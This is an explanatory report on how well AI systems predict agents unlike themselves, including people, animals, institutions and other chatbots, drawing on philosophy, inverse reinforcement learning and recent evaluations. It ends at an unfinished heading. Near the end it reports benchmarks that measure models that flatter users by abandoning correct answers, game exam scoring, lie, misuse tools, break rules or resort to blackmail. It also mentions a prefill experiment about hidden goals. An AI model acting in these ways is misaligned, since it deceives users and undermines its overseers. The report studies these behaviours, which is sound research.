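# Can AI systems accurately model agents built very differently from themselves?

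## What does it mean to model another agent?

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions based on it, such as a person, an AI system, an animal or an organisation. Agents that interact have to anticipate each other. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how they do this, mostly when the agents are much alike. AI systems increasingly have to anticipate agents that are very unlike them.

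Suppose a hospital group asks an AI agent to buy 500 infusion pumps, which meter drugs into a patient's vein. The agent plans to make three offers. It will propose a price to the supplier's AI sales system. It will invite a human buyer at a neighbouring hospital to join the order and share a bulk discount. Because the pump is a new design, it will also offer the national regulator six months of extra safety data in return for early approval. Any of the three may refuse, and the agent has to guess which will before it commits itself.

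In this example, the purchasing agent is the predictor, and its targets are the supplier's AI, the human buyer and the regulator. The predictor's agent model of a target is whatever it uses to make guesses about that target. (This report uses "agent model" because "model" alone usually means a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.) *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the computer science, treats an agent model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and predicts the target's next action, its goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to, such as "aggressive". For actions, this can be written as P(a | H), the probability that the target takes action a after history H. One of the oldest methods, "fictitious play" from 1951, estimates this probability by counting past actions. If the supplier's AI has accepted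 six of the last ten offers like this one, the estimated probability of acceptance is 0.6.

### Predicting, explaining and using a prediction

Fictitious play predicts an act without explaining it. An explanation might be that the supplier's AI will accept because it wants to clear its stock before the quarter ends and believes that no other customer is coming. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to predict or explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to an agent.

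Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, point out that a predictor can be perfectly accurate without describing the target's mental state, because it may rely on something that merely correlates with what the target is considering. For example, a purchasing agent might notice that a supplier accepts offers in the last week of March, but this pattern would stop holding if the supplier changed its accounting year. An agent model with the right explanation would still predict correctly after the change, which is the main practical reason to want one.

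Using a prediction well is a separate skill from making one. Suppose a discount of £10 a pump would save £5,000 if the supplier's AI accepts, while a refusal would cost £6,000 in delay. At a 0.6 chance of acceptance, the offer is worth 0.6 × 5,000 − 0.4 × 6,000, or £600 on average. If the true chance is 0.5, the same offer loses £500 on average. So a fairly small error in the agent model can reverse the decision. Even a predictor with an accurate agent model can lose the advantage by ignoring the model when it decides.

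In simple games described by Riemer and colleagues, prominent open models predicted the other player well but then failed to choose good actions in response. Models can also fail at an earlier step, when they know what a character believes but misjudge the character's behaviour. In *SimpleToM* (2024), strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified a character's state of mind more than 95% of the time but scored between 10% and 24.9% when asked to judge the character's behaviour. Those scores are far below random guessing, so the mistakes must have leaned consistently in one direction. People can show a similar split. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites clinical cases in which someone correctly identifies what others believe but fails to use that knowledge to predict what they will do.

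### What a language model has to go on

In pre-training, the first of two stages in making a language model, developers adjust a large neural network until it predicts well how text continues, across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Predicting text well already requires something like models of agents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks an old colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on David wanting the job and Linda not knowing it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds a reason to expect this of text in general: a speaker's values and style persist from one document to the next, so working out who is speaking makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

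In the second stage, post-training, developers give the network dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that the resulting assistant is best understood as one more character that the network builds from the humans, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it helps explain some odd behaviour. For example, when a user asks why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

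Of the three targets in the hospital case, this training teaches the most about the human buyer. Millions of people have left first-hand records of negotiating, complaining, hesitating and changing their minds, and the buyer's emails will look much like those records. There is less evidence about people who write little, or who write in languages with little text online.

Text about AI systems is plentiful too, but much of it describes them in human terms or comes from fiction. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, checked whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" where research abstracts refer to a system. By December 2024, 48% of abstracts on language models had at least one sentence where the human pronoun fitted better. Fiction also influences what models write. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus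 4 with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. A language model's idea of the supplier's AI may therefore depend a good deal on how people imagine AI.

Animals give no first-hand testimony, so everything in the training text about octopuses comes from people who watched them. Institutions are an intermediate case. A regulator publishes a great deal, which can make the record seem more complete than it is, but its rules, decisions and press releases show only the end of the process. The disputes between departments that decided the outcome mostly stay in meetings and internal mail, which are not in the training data.

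### Two accounts of how minds predict minds

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how people predict one another, and the two main accounts imply that predictions will fail in different ways when the agent being predicted is unfamiliar.

On the first account, the theory-theory, people apply a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children build this theory roughly as scientists build theirs, by forming hypotheses and revising them against evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a sample law that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. If the human buyer wants to save money and believes a joint order saves money, the law predicts that the buyer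 will join. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, describe the theory as a stored body of information "or perhaps misinformation" about psychological processes. That qualification matters here because a theory learned from people may be false of anything else.

The rival account is self-simulation, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's position and aims, uses their own decision-making to choose a move, and predicts that the opponent will choose the same one. The player doesn't need a theory of chess players. Heal (2003), in *Replication and Functionalism*, complains that the theory-based approach has us view other people "as we view stars, clouds or geological formations", as objects with hidden inner workings, when we could think the matter through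 as they would.

For example, an engineer can predict how a plane will behave in a storm by reasoning from its specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or by building a replica and testing it. In self-simulation, the predictor doesn't need to build a replica because it already is one.

*Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (Gordon, 2025) centres on the idea that the brain saves effort by treating the facts as the same for everyone and making corrections only where a prediction fails, much as video compression stores each frame as a copy of the last one plus the differences. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into a puddle, an observer makes sense of his behaviour by removing the puddle from the facts the man is acting on. Gordon thinks this method worked well in small groups whose members shared a world, but might no longer be effective with people from distant cultures, where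 the corrections become extensive.

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a difficulty about how far corrections to a simulation can go. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind has to use their knowledge of physics to imagine what happens, so the pretence adds nothing to the theory. Heal and Goldman replied that simulation can run without theory only where the two systems are relevantly similar, as people are to one another. Heal accepts that simulation fails in some human cases. If a friend has taken an unfamiliar drug, imagining oneself in the friend's place doesn't help, and one needs information about what the drug does.

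That reply reasonably defends self-simulation among people, but it also shows two ways the method should fail. The predictor may put in the wrong beliefs and goals, for instance by forgetting that the human buyer has never seen the supplier's price list, which more information can fix. Or the predictor may decide differently from the target, in which case the prediction will be wrong even if the beliefs and goals are accurate.

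The second fault is also hard for the simulator to notice. The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a simulator must at least hold the theory that others are similar to it. Defenders answered that the simulator only has to be similar, not believe that it is, just as salt dissolves without a theory of chemistry. But if the process never checks for similarity, it won't detect when similarity is missing.

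Theories fail on unfamiliar targets for a different reason. The law about wants and beliefs assumes that the target has wants and beliefs. To apply it to the regulator, a predictor must first decide what "the regulator" wants, when its lawyers and engineers may want different things. An advantage of theories is that a predictor can replace them. It can learn how approval committees vote more easily than it can make itself work like a committee.

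Many philosophers now accept some mixture of the two accounts for people. The division is less clear for language models, because it is unclear whose decision-making would be used to simulate the target's. The assistant could predict what it would do in the target's place. The underlying network could also continue the text as a hospital buyer would write it. This is closer to what Gordon calls simulating another person in that person's situation, and it depends on the training data containing enough examples of such people.

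Language models may owe some of their success to checking whether a representation matches the world, which requires neither a theory nor a simulation of minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, handles stories in which a character has a false belief about where something is. One group of the network's components tracked whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The same check would apply to an out-of-date photograph, which involves no mind. The paper leaves open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs.

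### What "built differently" covers

A target can resemble the agent modeling it in some relevant ways and differ from it in others. The table compares three targets with a chatbot that is trying to predict them.

| Dimension | A rival company's chatbot | An octopus | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and senses | No body; text and often images | Eight arms, suckers that taste | No body; filings and testimony |
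| Learning history | Much the same public text, similar tuning | Evolution, then a short and mostly solitary life | Statutes, precedents, past scandals |
| Memory | The current conversation and any saved notes | Its own experience | Files, and staff who come and go |
| Speed | Seconds | A fraction of a second when it flees | Often months |
| Goals | Helping users within its developer's rules | Food, shelter, mating | A legal duty, under budget and political pressure |
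| One mind or many | One network, running as many copies | One animal, with much of its nervous system in its arms | Many people under rules for voting and reporting |

Differences in the senses make it harder for agents to model each other. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses altered false-belief tasks, some of which involve a transparent container. A model that has learned only from language has never seen a transparent bag, and it may miss that a character can see what is inside. Stating this explicitly removes many of the errors, which suggests that they came less from poor reasoning about minds than from limited knowledge of how vision works.

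People misjudge what language models can do when they assume the models read numbers one digit at a time. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that a model receives text in chunks called tokens, so a common number such as 100 may arrive as a single symbol. The model can then get large sums wrong for a reason that has little to do with arithmetic. Researchers have made the same kind of error with dogs. Early experiments seemed to show that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, but later work found that the moving container was distracting them.

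Memory and learning change what the predictor has to track. Albrecht and Stone distinguish a target that responds only to its latest observation from one that draws on the whole history and adapts. A sales chatbot with no saved notes will treat the hospital's second lowball offer like the first, while the human buyer will remember the first and may hold it against the hospital. Speed also matters, because a fast target can change its position many times before a slow predictor has finished analyzing the first one. The target may also have goals that the predictor has never had reason to pursue.

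The last dimension is probably the easiest to overlook, because we talk about a regulator as one thing. Three committee members can each rank three options sensibly and still produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single consistent chooser would do. Copies of one chatbot, by contrast, are likely to make correlated choices even though they look like separate agents, so a predictor that treats a hundred copies as a hundred independent opinions will be far too confident.

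Two chatbots from rival companies are similar on most of these dimensions, and to a degree they also behave alike. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve model set-ups from six companies on nine behavioural tests. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a given model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Results varied widely between tests. Only about 4% of the reliably measured variation in which school and university subjects a model found hard was peculiar to that model, compared with about 97% on some tests of how it followed company policy while acting as an agent. The supplier's AI is doing the second kind of work, where similar construction is a weak guide to behaviour even between chatbots.

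### Three sources of error

Projection means assuming, without evidence, that a target shares one's own beliefs, preferences or ways of deciding. A generic picture is an idea of how a class of agents (such as AI assistants or regulators) behaves, which the predictor applies to one member. An assumption of rationality means expecting the target to choose whatever best serves its goals, unaffected by habits, mistakes or limits on how much it can work out.

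The three routes can be hard to tell apart from a single prediction. Suppose the purchasing agent expects the supplier's AI to accept a price slightly above cost. It may expect this because it would accept such a price itself, because AI assistants tend to be agreeable, or because a small profit is better for the supplier than none. All three lead to the same prediction, so if the supplier's AI accepts, its acceptance doesn't show which one the agent used. If the supplier's managers have told their system to refuse every discount above 15%, regardless of stock levels, all three may fail together, and an agent that tried each one would still have found that they agreed.

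## How can one tell whether a model of another agent is accurate?

The obvious way to check a model of another agent is to compare its predictions with what the agent does. This works well enough for the agent's actions but much less well for its goals, because very different goals can produce the same actions, and watching for longer doesn't necessarily help.

### Why behaviour does not settle goals

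Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation, and a pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so the observer can predict everything the agent will do and only has to work out what the agent wants.

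Suppose a driver stops at a green light. At least three pairs fit.

| Reading | Reward for stopping | Reward for driving on | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent planner who wants to stop | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| A planner who reliably does the opposite of what it wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| A fixed reflex with no goal | 0 | 0 | Stops, whatever the rewards are |

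All three drivers stop at this junction, and the same construction works at every other junction, so ten years of dashcam footage would fit all three readings equally well. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour.

Someone who only needs to know whether the car will stop can use any of the readings. But a self-driving system that takes over and tries to do what the driver wants should stop if the first reading is right and drive on if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a system does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

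Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits the driver must generate all of the driver's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The reflex reading adds only a short instruction to ignore rewards, and the other two readings in the table need only a little more code, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

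Most people would prefer a fourth reading, for example that the driver wants to get home but is tired and misread the light. That reading is probably longer, because it has to specify how tiredness affects this driver's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to shift what people will pay for something. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of this shift and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

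They argue this last step only informally. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, simplicity can't separate a sensible account of someone's goals from its exact opposite. If one reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible account and has the planner work against the reversed rewards, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

People still often agree on how to interpret each other, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For the driver, they might include that people usually want to arrive somewhere and do what they think will get them there, which rules out all three readings in the table. These assumptions seem fine for people, but an AI system that applied them to an octopus or a rival's chatbot might be projecting, and the target's behaviour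 wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake.

### What happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong

Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, usually assume that the target is rational or nearly so. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that assumption an observer can make and still infer the right goals. An observer who assumes that the target always takes the best action has no guarantee of doing so if the target departs from this in any way.

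A less strict assumption is Boltzmann rationality, on which the target takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the target and β measures how strongly the target favors higher-value actions. Suppose the supplier's AI accepts a certain offer 73% of the time. If β is 1, accepting is worth about 1 unit more to it than refusing. If β is 2, the difference is about half a unit. An observer who assumes the wrong β gets the size of the preference wrong but still learns that the supplier's AI prefers to accept. Skalse and Abate proved that this holds generally. They also proved that the assumption identifies the target's best actions whenever the target takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.

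Errors about patience are more dangerous. Suppose the supplier's AI chooses £100,000 now over £115,000 next year. If it values next year's pound at 85p, the later payment is worth £97,750 to it, and impatience explains the choice. An observer who thinks the figure is 90p will believe the AI values the later payment at £103,500, and will have to invent another motive for the refusal, such as a dislike of long contracts.

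Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can make the inferred goals almost unrelated to the real ones. So can small errors about how the target's actions change its surroundings. These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how common they are. An observer who already knows that the target's goals are of a limited kind may be able to rule them out. Still, a roughly correct model of how a target decides does not by itself guarantee a roughly correct model of what it wants.

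### Scoring predictions of behaviour

Predictions of actions are easier to check, though a good score can still mislead in several ways.

The test should use held-out cases, meaning cases the predictor didn't use to form its model of the agent. If the purchasing agent has seen the supplier's AI answer 50 offers, it can probably find some rule that fits all 50, perhaps one that relies on a coincidence about Tuesdays. If it forms the rule on 40 offers and tests it on the other ten, a rule that relies on coincidence will usually fail. Holding out cases also limits how freely an observer can reinterpret the driver's behavior at the green light, because the observer has to commit to a reading before the driver reaches the next junction. But the held-out cases need to resemble the ones that matter. If all 50 offers were for syringes, success on the last ten is only weak evidence that the rule works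 for infusion pumps.

A score also needs a baseline, a simple prediction that an agent model should beat. If the supplier's AI accepts 85% of offers, a predictor that always answers "accept" is right 85% of the time. An agent model that is right 90% of the time has cut the errors from 15 in 100 to 10, which is useful but much less impressive than "90% accurate" sounds. For an unfamiliar target, the best baseline is often the average behaviour of similar agents. Blandfort and Pawar's correlation of 0.53 between a language model and the average of its rivals is one such baseline, so a predictor that scored 0.5 on one of those models might use no information specific to that model.

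The choice of measure also matters, because correlation shows whether predictions rise and fall with the truth but not whether they are the right size. Suppose four price cuts raise sales by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a predictor expects 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2.5 points. Someone who guessed 2.5 every time would have an average error of only 1 point. R-squared, as forecasters use it on held-out cases, does penalize predictions for being the wrong size. It equals 1 minus the predictor's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average. Here that is 1 − 30/5, or −5, while the constant guess would score 0.

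A model can predict which effects will be larger without predicting their sizes accurately. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. The study used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers and computed the effects from the simulation. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as well as pooled human forecasts did, but systematically overestimated their size. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), put the correlation at 0.85. A campaign could use such predictions to choose the best of five messages, but would have to scale them down before judging whether that message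 is worth its cost.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor can't reach a correlation of 1 if the measurements contain random error. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Calculating it requires the measure's reliability, the share of the variation in the measurements that reflects real differences rather than chance.

Suppose researchers measure how cautious each of 100 chatbots is. The real differences have a variance of 16 and random error adds 9, for a total of 25, so the reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. A perfect predictor would know each chatbot's true caution but couldn't know the error. Its correlation with the measurements would be the standard deviation of the real differences divided by that of the measurements, which is 4/5, or 0.8. In general, the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability.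 Researchers can estimate the reliability by measuring every chatbot twice and correlating the two rounds, which should give about 0.64 here.

Accounting for the ceiling can reverse a conclusion about which target a predictor models better. Suppose a predictor scores 0.70 on chatbots whose behaviour researchers measure with a reliability of 0.95, and 0.60 on people whose behaviour they measure with a reliability of 0.40. The ceilings are about 0.97 and 0.63, so the predictor comes much closer to its ceiling on the people, even though its raw score is lower.

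A similar limit applies to single choices. If the supplier's AI accepts at random 60% of the time, nobody can predict its individual answers with more than 60% accuracy. The calculation covers only random error. If a badly worded question misleads a target in the same way each time, the measure will look reliable and have a high ceiling even though it measures the wrong thing.

### Contamination by published experiments

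A further problem with language models is that when one "predicts" the result of a famous experiment, it may be recalling that result from its training data. Researchers cannot prevent this by holding out cases from their own files. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data, as one would expect if it were relying on its training data.

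The cleanest way to rule out memorization is to test a model on results first made public after its training data ends. Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for part of their archive, and the correlations stayed high, so memory of the published results can't explain most of GPT-4's success there. The finding also suggests that the earlier failure on novel data wasn't a fixed limit of language models.

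Where the dates don't allow this, researchers can test directly whether a model remembers the results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) concerns AI agents that reanalyse published studies. In its test, the agent sees a paper's reference and main claim, but not the data, and has to give the size of the effect. If the answer falls within 0.05 of the published figure, in units of Cohen's d (the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation), the test flags the study as possibly contaminated. The paper's main results largely held up under this check. The test can produce false positives, because a well-informed guess can land within 0.05 by luck, and false negatives, because a model may remember that an effect was positive without remembering its size.

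Contamination is probably a bigger worry for unusual targets than for ordinary ones, because there are fewer experiments on them and the striking ones get retold many times.

### Does GPT-4o have a theory of minds?

A predictor could pass all of these tests and still lack a unified account of how minds work. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to test for such an account without requiring it to match the human one. They reasoned that a theory of how mental states cause behaviour should apply the same principles from case to case, carry over to new settings, and give consistent answers whether it is used to predict actions from mental states or to infer mental states from actions.

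In the first task Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character can't see inside but has beliefs about the contents, and likes at least one of the fruits. For all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, they asked GPT-4o which container the character would open and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They compared these probabilities with the output of a rule-based program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort as people are thought to, and of simpler versions that ignore one or more of these factors.

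GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full program. Always answering "box" was a demanding baseline, because the full program predicts "box" in 85% of cases. Crossing the room is only worthwhile if the character thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit they dislike. GPT-4o still matched the full program better than it matched this baseline, so it identified at least some of the exceptions.

The second task has the same logical structure as the first, with films in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each may be action, romance or both. If GPT-4o were applying one theory to both tasks, its answers in the fruit task should closely predict its answers in the film task, but the correlation for predicted actions was only 0.48. When Muchovej and colleagues instead gave the action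 and asked for the mental state, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.39 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 for desires.

The last test checks whether a model's inferences about minds match its predictions of actions within one setting. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that a man will cross the room only if he thinks the box holds a fruit he dislikes. When it reads that he crossed the room believing that the box held apples, it should infer that he dislikes apples. GPT-4o would pass even with this bizarre theory of behaviour, as long as its inferences matched its predictions. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o's action predictions implied about the characters' minds, then compared this with what it inferred when asked directly. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, an earlier short paper by Muchovej, Lee and colleagues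 (2025), gives the correlations for the film task as 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs had carried over best between settings, but they were almost unrelated to its own predictions of what people with those beliefs would do.

GPT-4o does better on a looser version of the test, which requires only that it predict the character's actual action when given the mental state it inferred. In the film task, it did so between 81% and 89% of the time, compared with about half for random inferences. The 2025 paper describes this as "striking agreement", while the 2026 paper counts similar results as a failure, on the grounds that a real causal theory should score close to 100%. Both descriptions seem fair, because GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are connected, but too loosely to come from a single theory.

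This result does not settle the question for language models in general. Muchovej and colleagues tested one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024, and systems have improved a great deal since. They expected other models to do similarly but didn't check, partly because the method needs the probabilities behind each answer, which some developers don't release. The two tasks may also be less alike than their logic suggests, since an 85-minute wait is a much greater nuisance than a 50-step walk. They also compared the model with a program rather than with people who took both tests, so it's unclear how close to 1 the human correlations would be.

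### Language models as targets

GPT-4o was the predictor in that experiment. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) instead examines whether an observer can predict language models' behavior by attributing beliefs to them.

In one study, nine models were given 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For every case, each model answered 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats, and 13 asked for a decision.

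If a model acts on a belief, a single probability should account for all 16 answers. Suppose it treats a patient as having a 15% chance of kidney disease. It should screen the patient if told to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance, but not if the threshold is 20%. It should accept a bet that pays 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise, since that bet breaks even at 10%, and decline one that pays only 4. Smolin and Wilder also posed the same choices by stating how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm.

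They wrote the belief as a number z between 0 and 1, and assumed that the chance of a "yes" to a given question follows

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), α and β are fixed for each question, and β is positive. The formula is deliberately rigid. With a flexible enough link between z and the answers, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, much as a suitable planner lets any goal explain the driver. Here, a stronger belief always has to make a "yes" more likely.

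For each model, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. R-squared, with each question's average answer as the baseline, was between 60% and 90%. Both scores were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible link made almost no difference.

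A harder test used types of decision, and whole subject areas, that had not been used to fit the formula. The formula still predicted the strongest models' decisions accurately, but its predictions for weaker models got worse. Weaker models also changed their decisions when the wording changed, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail.

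So capable AI systems are, in at least one respect, easier to model than their strange construction might suggest. An observer can predict them well by treating them as holding beliefs, whether or not they have beliefs in any deeper sense. Often the observer only needs to ask, since for the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. However, the models in the experiment had no reason to mislead anyone, and a supplier's AI might have one during a negotiation.

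The study also made the observer's job easier than usual. The prompts mostly spelled out what the model should try to achieve, which removes most of the ambiguity about goals that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Each choice was a one-off decision about a yes-or-no fact. The observer was a statistical procedure fitted to hundreds of cases from the same model, so its success doesn't show how well one language model can predict another from a short description or a few examples.

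Smolin and Wilder's results also make it less clear what exactly the target is. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and sampled five probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which line of reasoning the model followed. If the purchasing agent questioned a fresh copy of the supplier's AI, it would learn something about the copy it was negotiating with, but it could miss conclusions that copy had reached through its own reasoning.

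## How well do language models predict other AI systems?

A purchasing agent that opens negotiations with an unfamiliar sales system has much less information than the statistical procedure in Smolin and Wilder's study used. It may have the name of the underlying model, the system's purpose, and a few earlier messages. Its predictions will depend mostly on its existing assumptions about AI systems.

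Blandfort and Pawar provide the most detailed evidence about those beliefs. They tested language models' knowledge of their own behaviour by comparing each model's description of itself with the measured behaviour of the other models, so their results also show how well one model's expectations fit another model's behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour on nine tests

One of the nine tests measures what models know. The others measure how often they give in to a user who disagrees, favour some demographic groups, game an exam's scoring, misuse tools under pressure, lie under pressure, break a company's rules, pass a customer on to a human, or do something drastic, such as blackmail, when their goals are threatened. The twelve model set-ups comprise six small or medium-sized models and two versions each of three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), one with step-by-step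 reasoning off and one with it on a low setting.

In the test for sycophancy, or caving in to the user, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 school and university subjects. Whenever it gets one right, a user insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for a subject is the share of correct answers it then abandons. If it abandons 2 of 10 correct answers in physics and 6 of 10 in philosophy, its rates are 20% and 60%. The predictor forecasts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates across the subjects kept for the final test.

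Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never change a correct answer in any subject, and it predicted the same of capable AI assistants in general. Because these forecasts were identical for every subject, they couldn't rank the subjects and scored zero. When Llama was given the exact questions and the user's objections, its forecasts of its own behaviour reached a correlation of 0.20. The other models' average rate of changing correct answers, which can be calculated without querying Llama, reached 0.37.

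Averaged over all the tests and models, the correlations with a model's measured behaviour were as follows.

| Evidence available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
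| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of that behaviour | 0.53 |

More evidence improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. If models had privileged access to their own tendencies, they should have predicted better when asked about themselves.

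The 0.35 is less striking than it looks, because averaging reduces noise. Each model misreads some items in its own way, and these errors partly cancel when many models' answers are combined. So the figure doesn't show that other models understand a model better than it understands itself. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and checks whose behaviour they fit. They correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. (The first figure isn't quite the 0.24 in the table because this analysis skips models that gave the same answer everywhere.)

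The 0.25 is probably the best single estimate here of how well one chatbot's expectations predict another chatbot's behavior. Averaging other models' behavior does much better, at 0.53, although averaging also reduces noise and uses measurements that a purchasing agent would rarely have. Models seem to have a generic picture of how AI assistants behave that is about as accurate for themselves as for other models.

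### Do names and records help?

These forecasts were about the model itself or about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also asked the six smaller models about one another by name, in exploratory work on the data they used to develop their methods. On the test of knowledge, a model's forecasts about itself when named correlated at 0.16 with its results, and its forecasts about the other models correlated at 0.15 with theirs. Every other model predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did. On the test of tool misuse, every model predicted that no named model would misbehave in any situation, so the forecasts did not distinguish risky situations from safe ones.

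When models were shown the exact questions, one model's forecasts about another matched the forecaster's own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). The forecaster probably starts working on each question while reading it, and finds it hard or easy regardless of which model the forecast is about. This looks like projection, but it needs confirming. A related pattern in the development data, in which models' forecasts better fit their own results on the same test, nearly disappeared in the final test.

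A record of a model's past behaviour is more useful for predicting it than the model's name. Given a model's measured rates, the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the model's remaining behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record, scoring 0.28 against 0.19. To check whether this was only because Claude Sonnet 4 is good at reading records, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. Their forecasts scored 0.24 from their own records and 0.25 from the others', so the useful information was in the record, and any competent reader could extract it. A log of the supplier's past replies should therefore help the purchasing agent about as much as it would help the supplier's AI.

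Another method is to test the target in invented situations. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from a description of each test, and measured what the models did in them. This took far more resources than asking and reached a correlation of only 0.14. The one exception was the test with blackmail and other drastic acts, where the invented scenarios reached 0.56, better than any other method. When GPT-5.5 also saw the original scenarios, that figure fell to 0.27, because GPT-5.5 copied their format (an inbox full of emails) but usually left out the pressure that had made models misbehave. A trial negotiation with the supplier's AI could fail in the same way if it looked realistic but left out whatever makes the real one difficult.

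### How much is there to know about one model?

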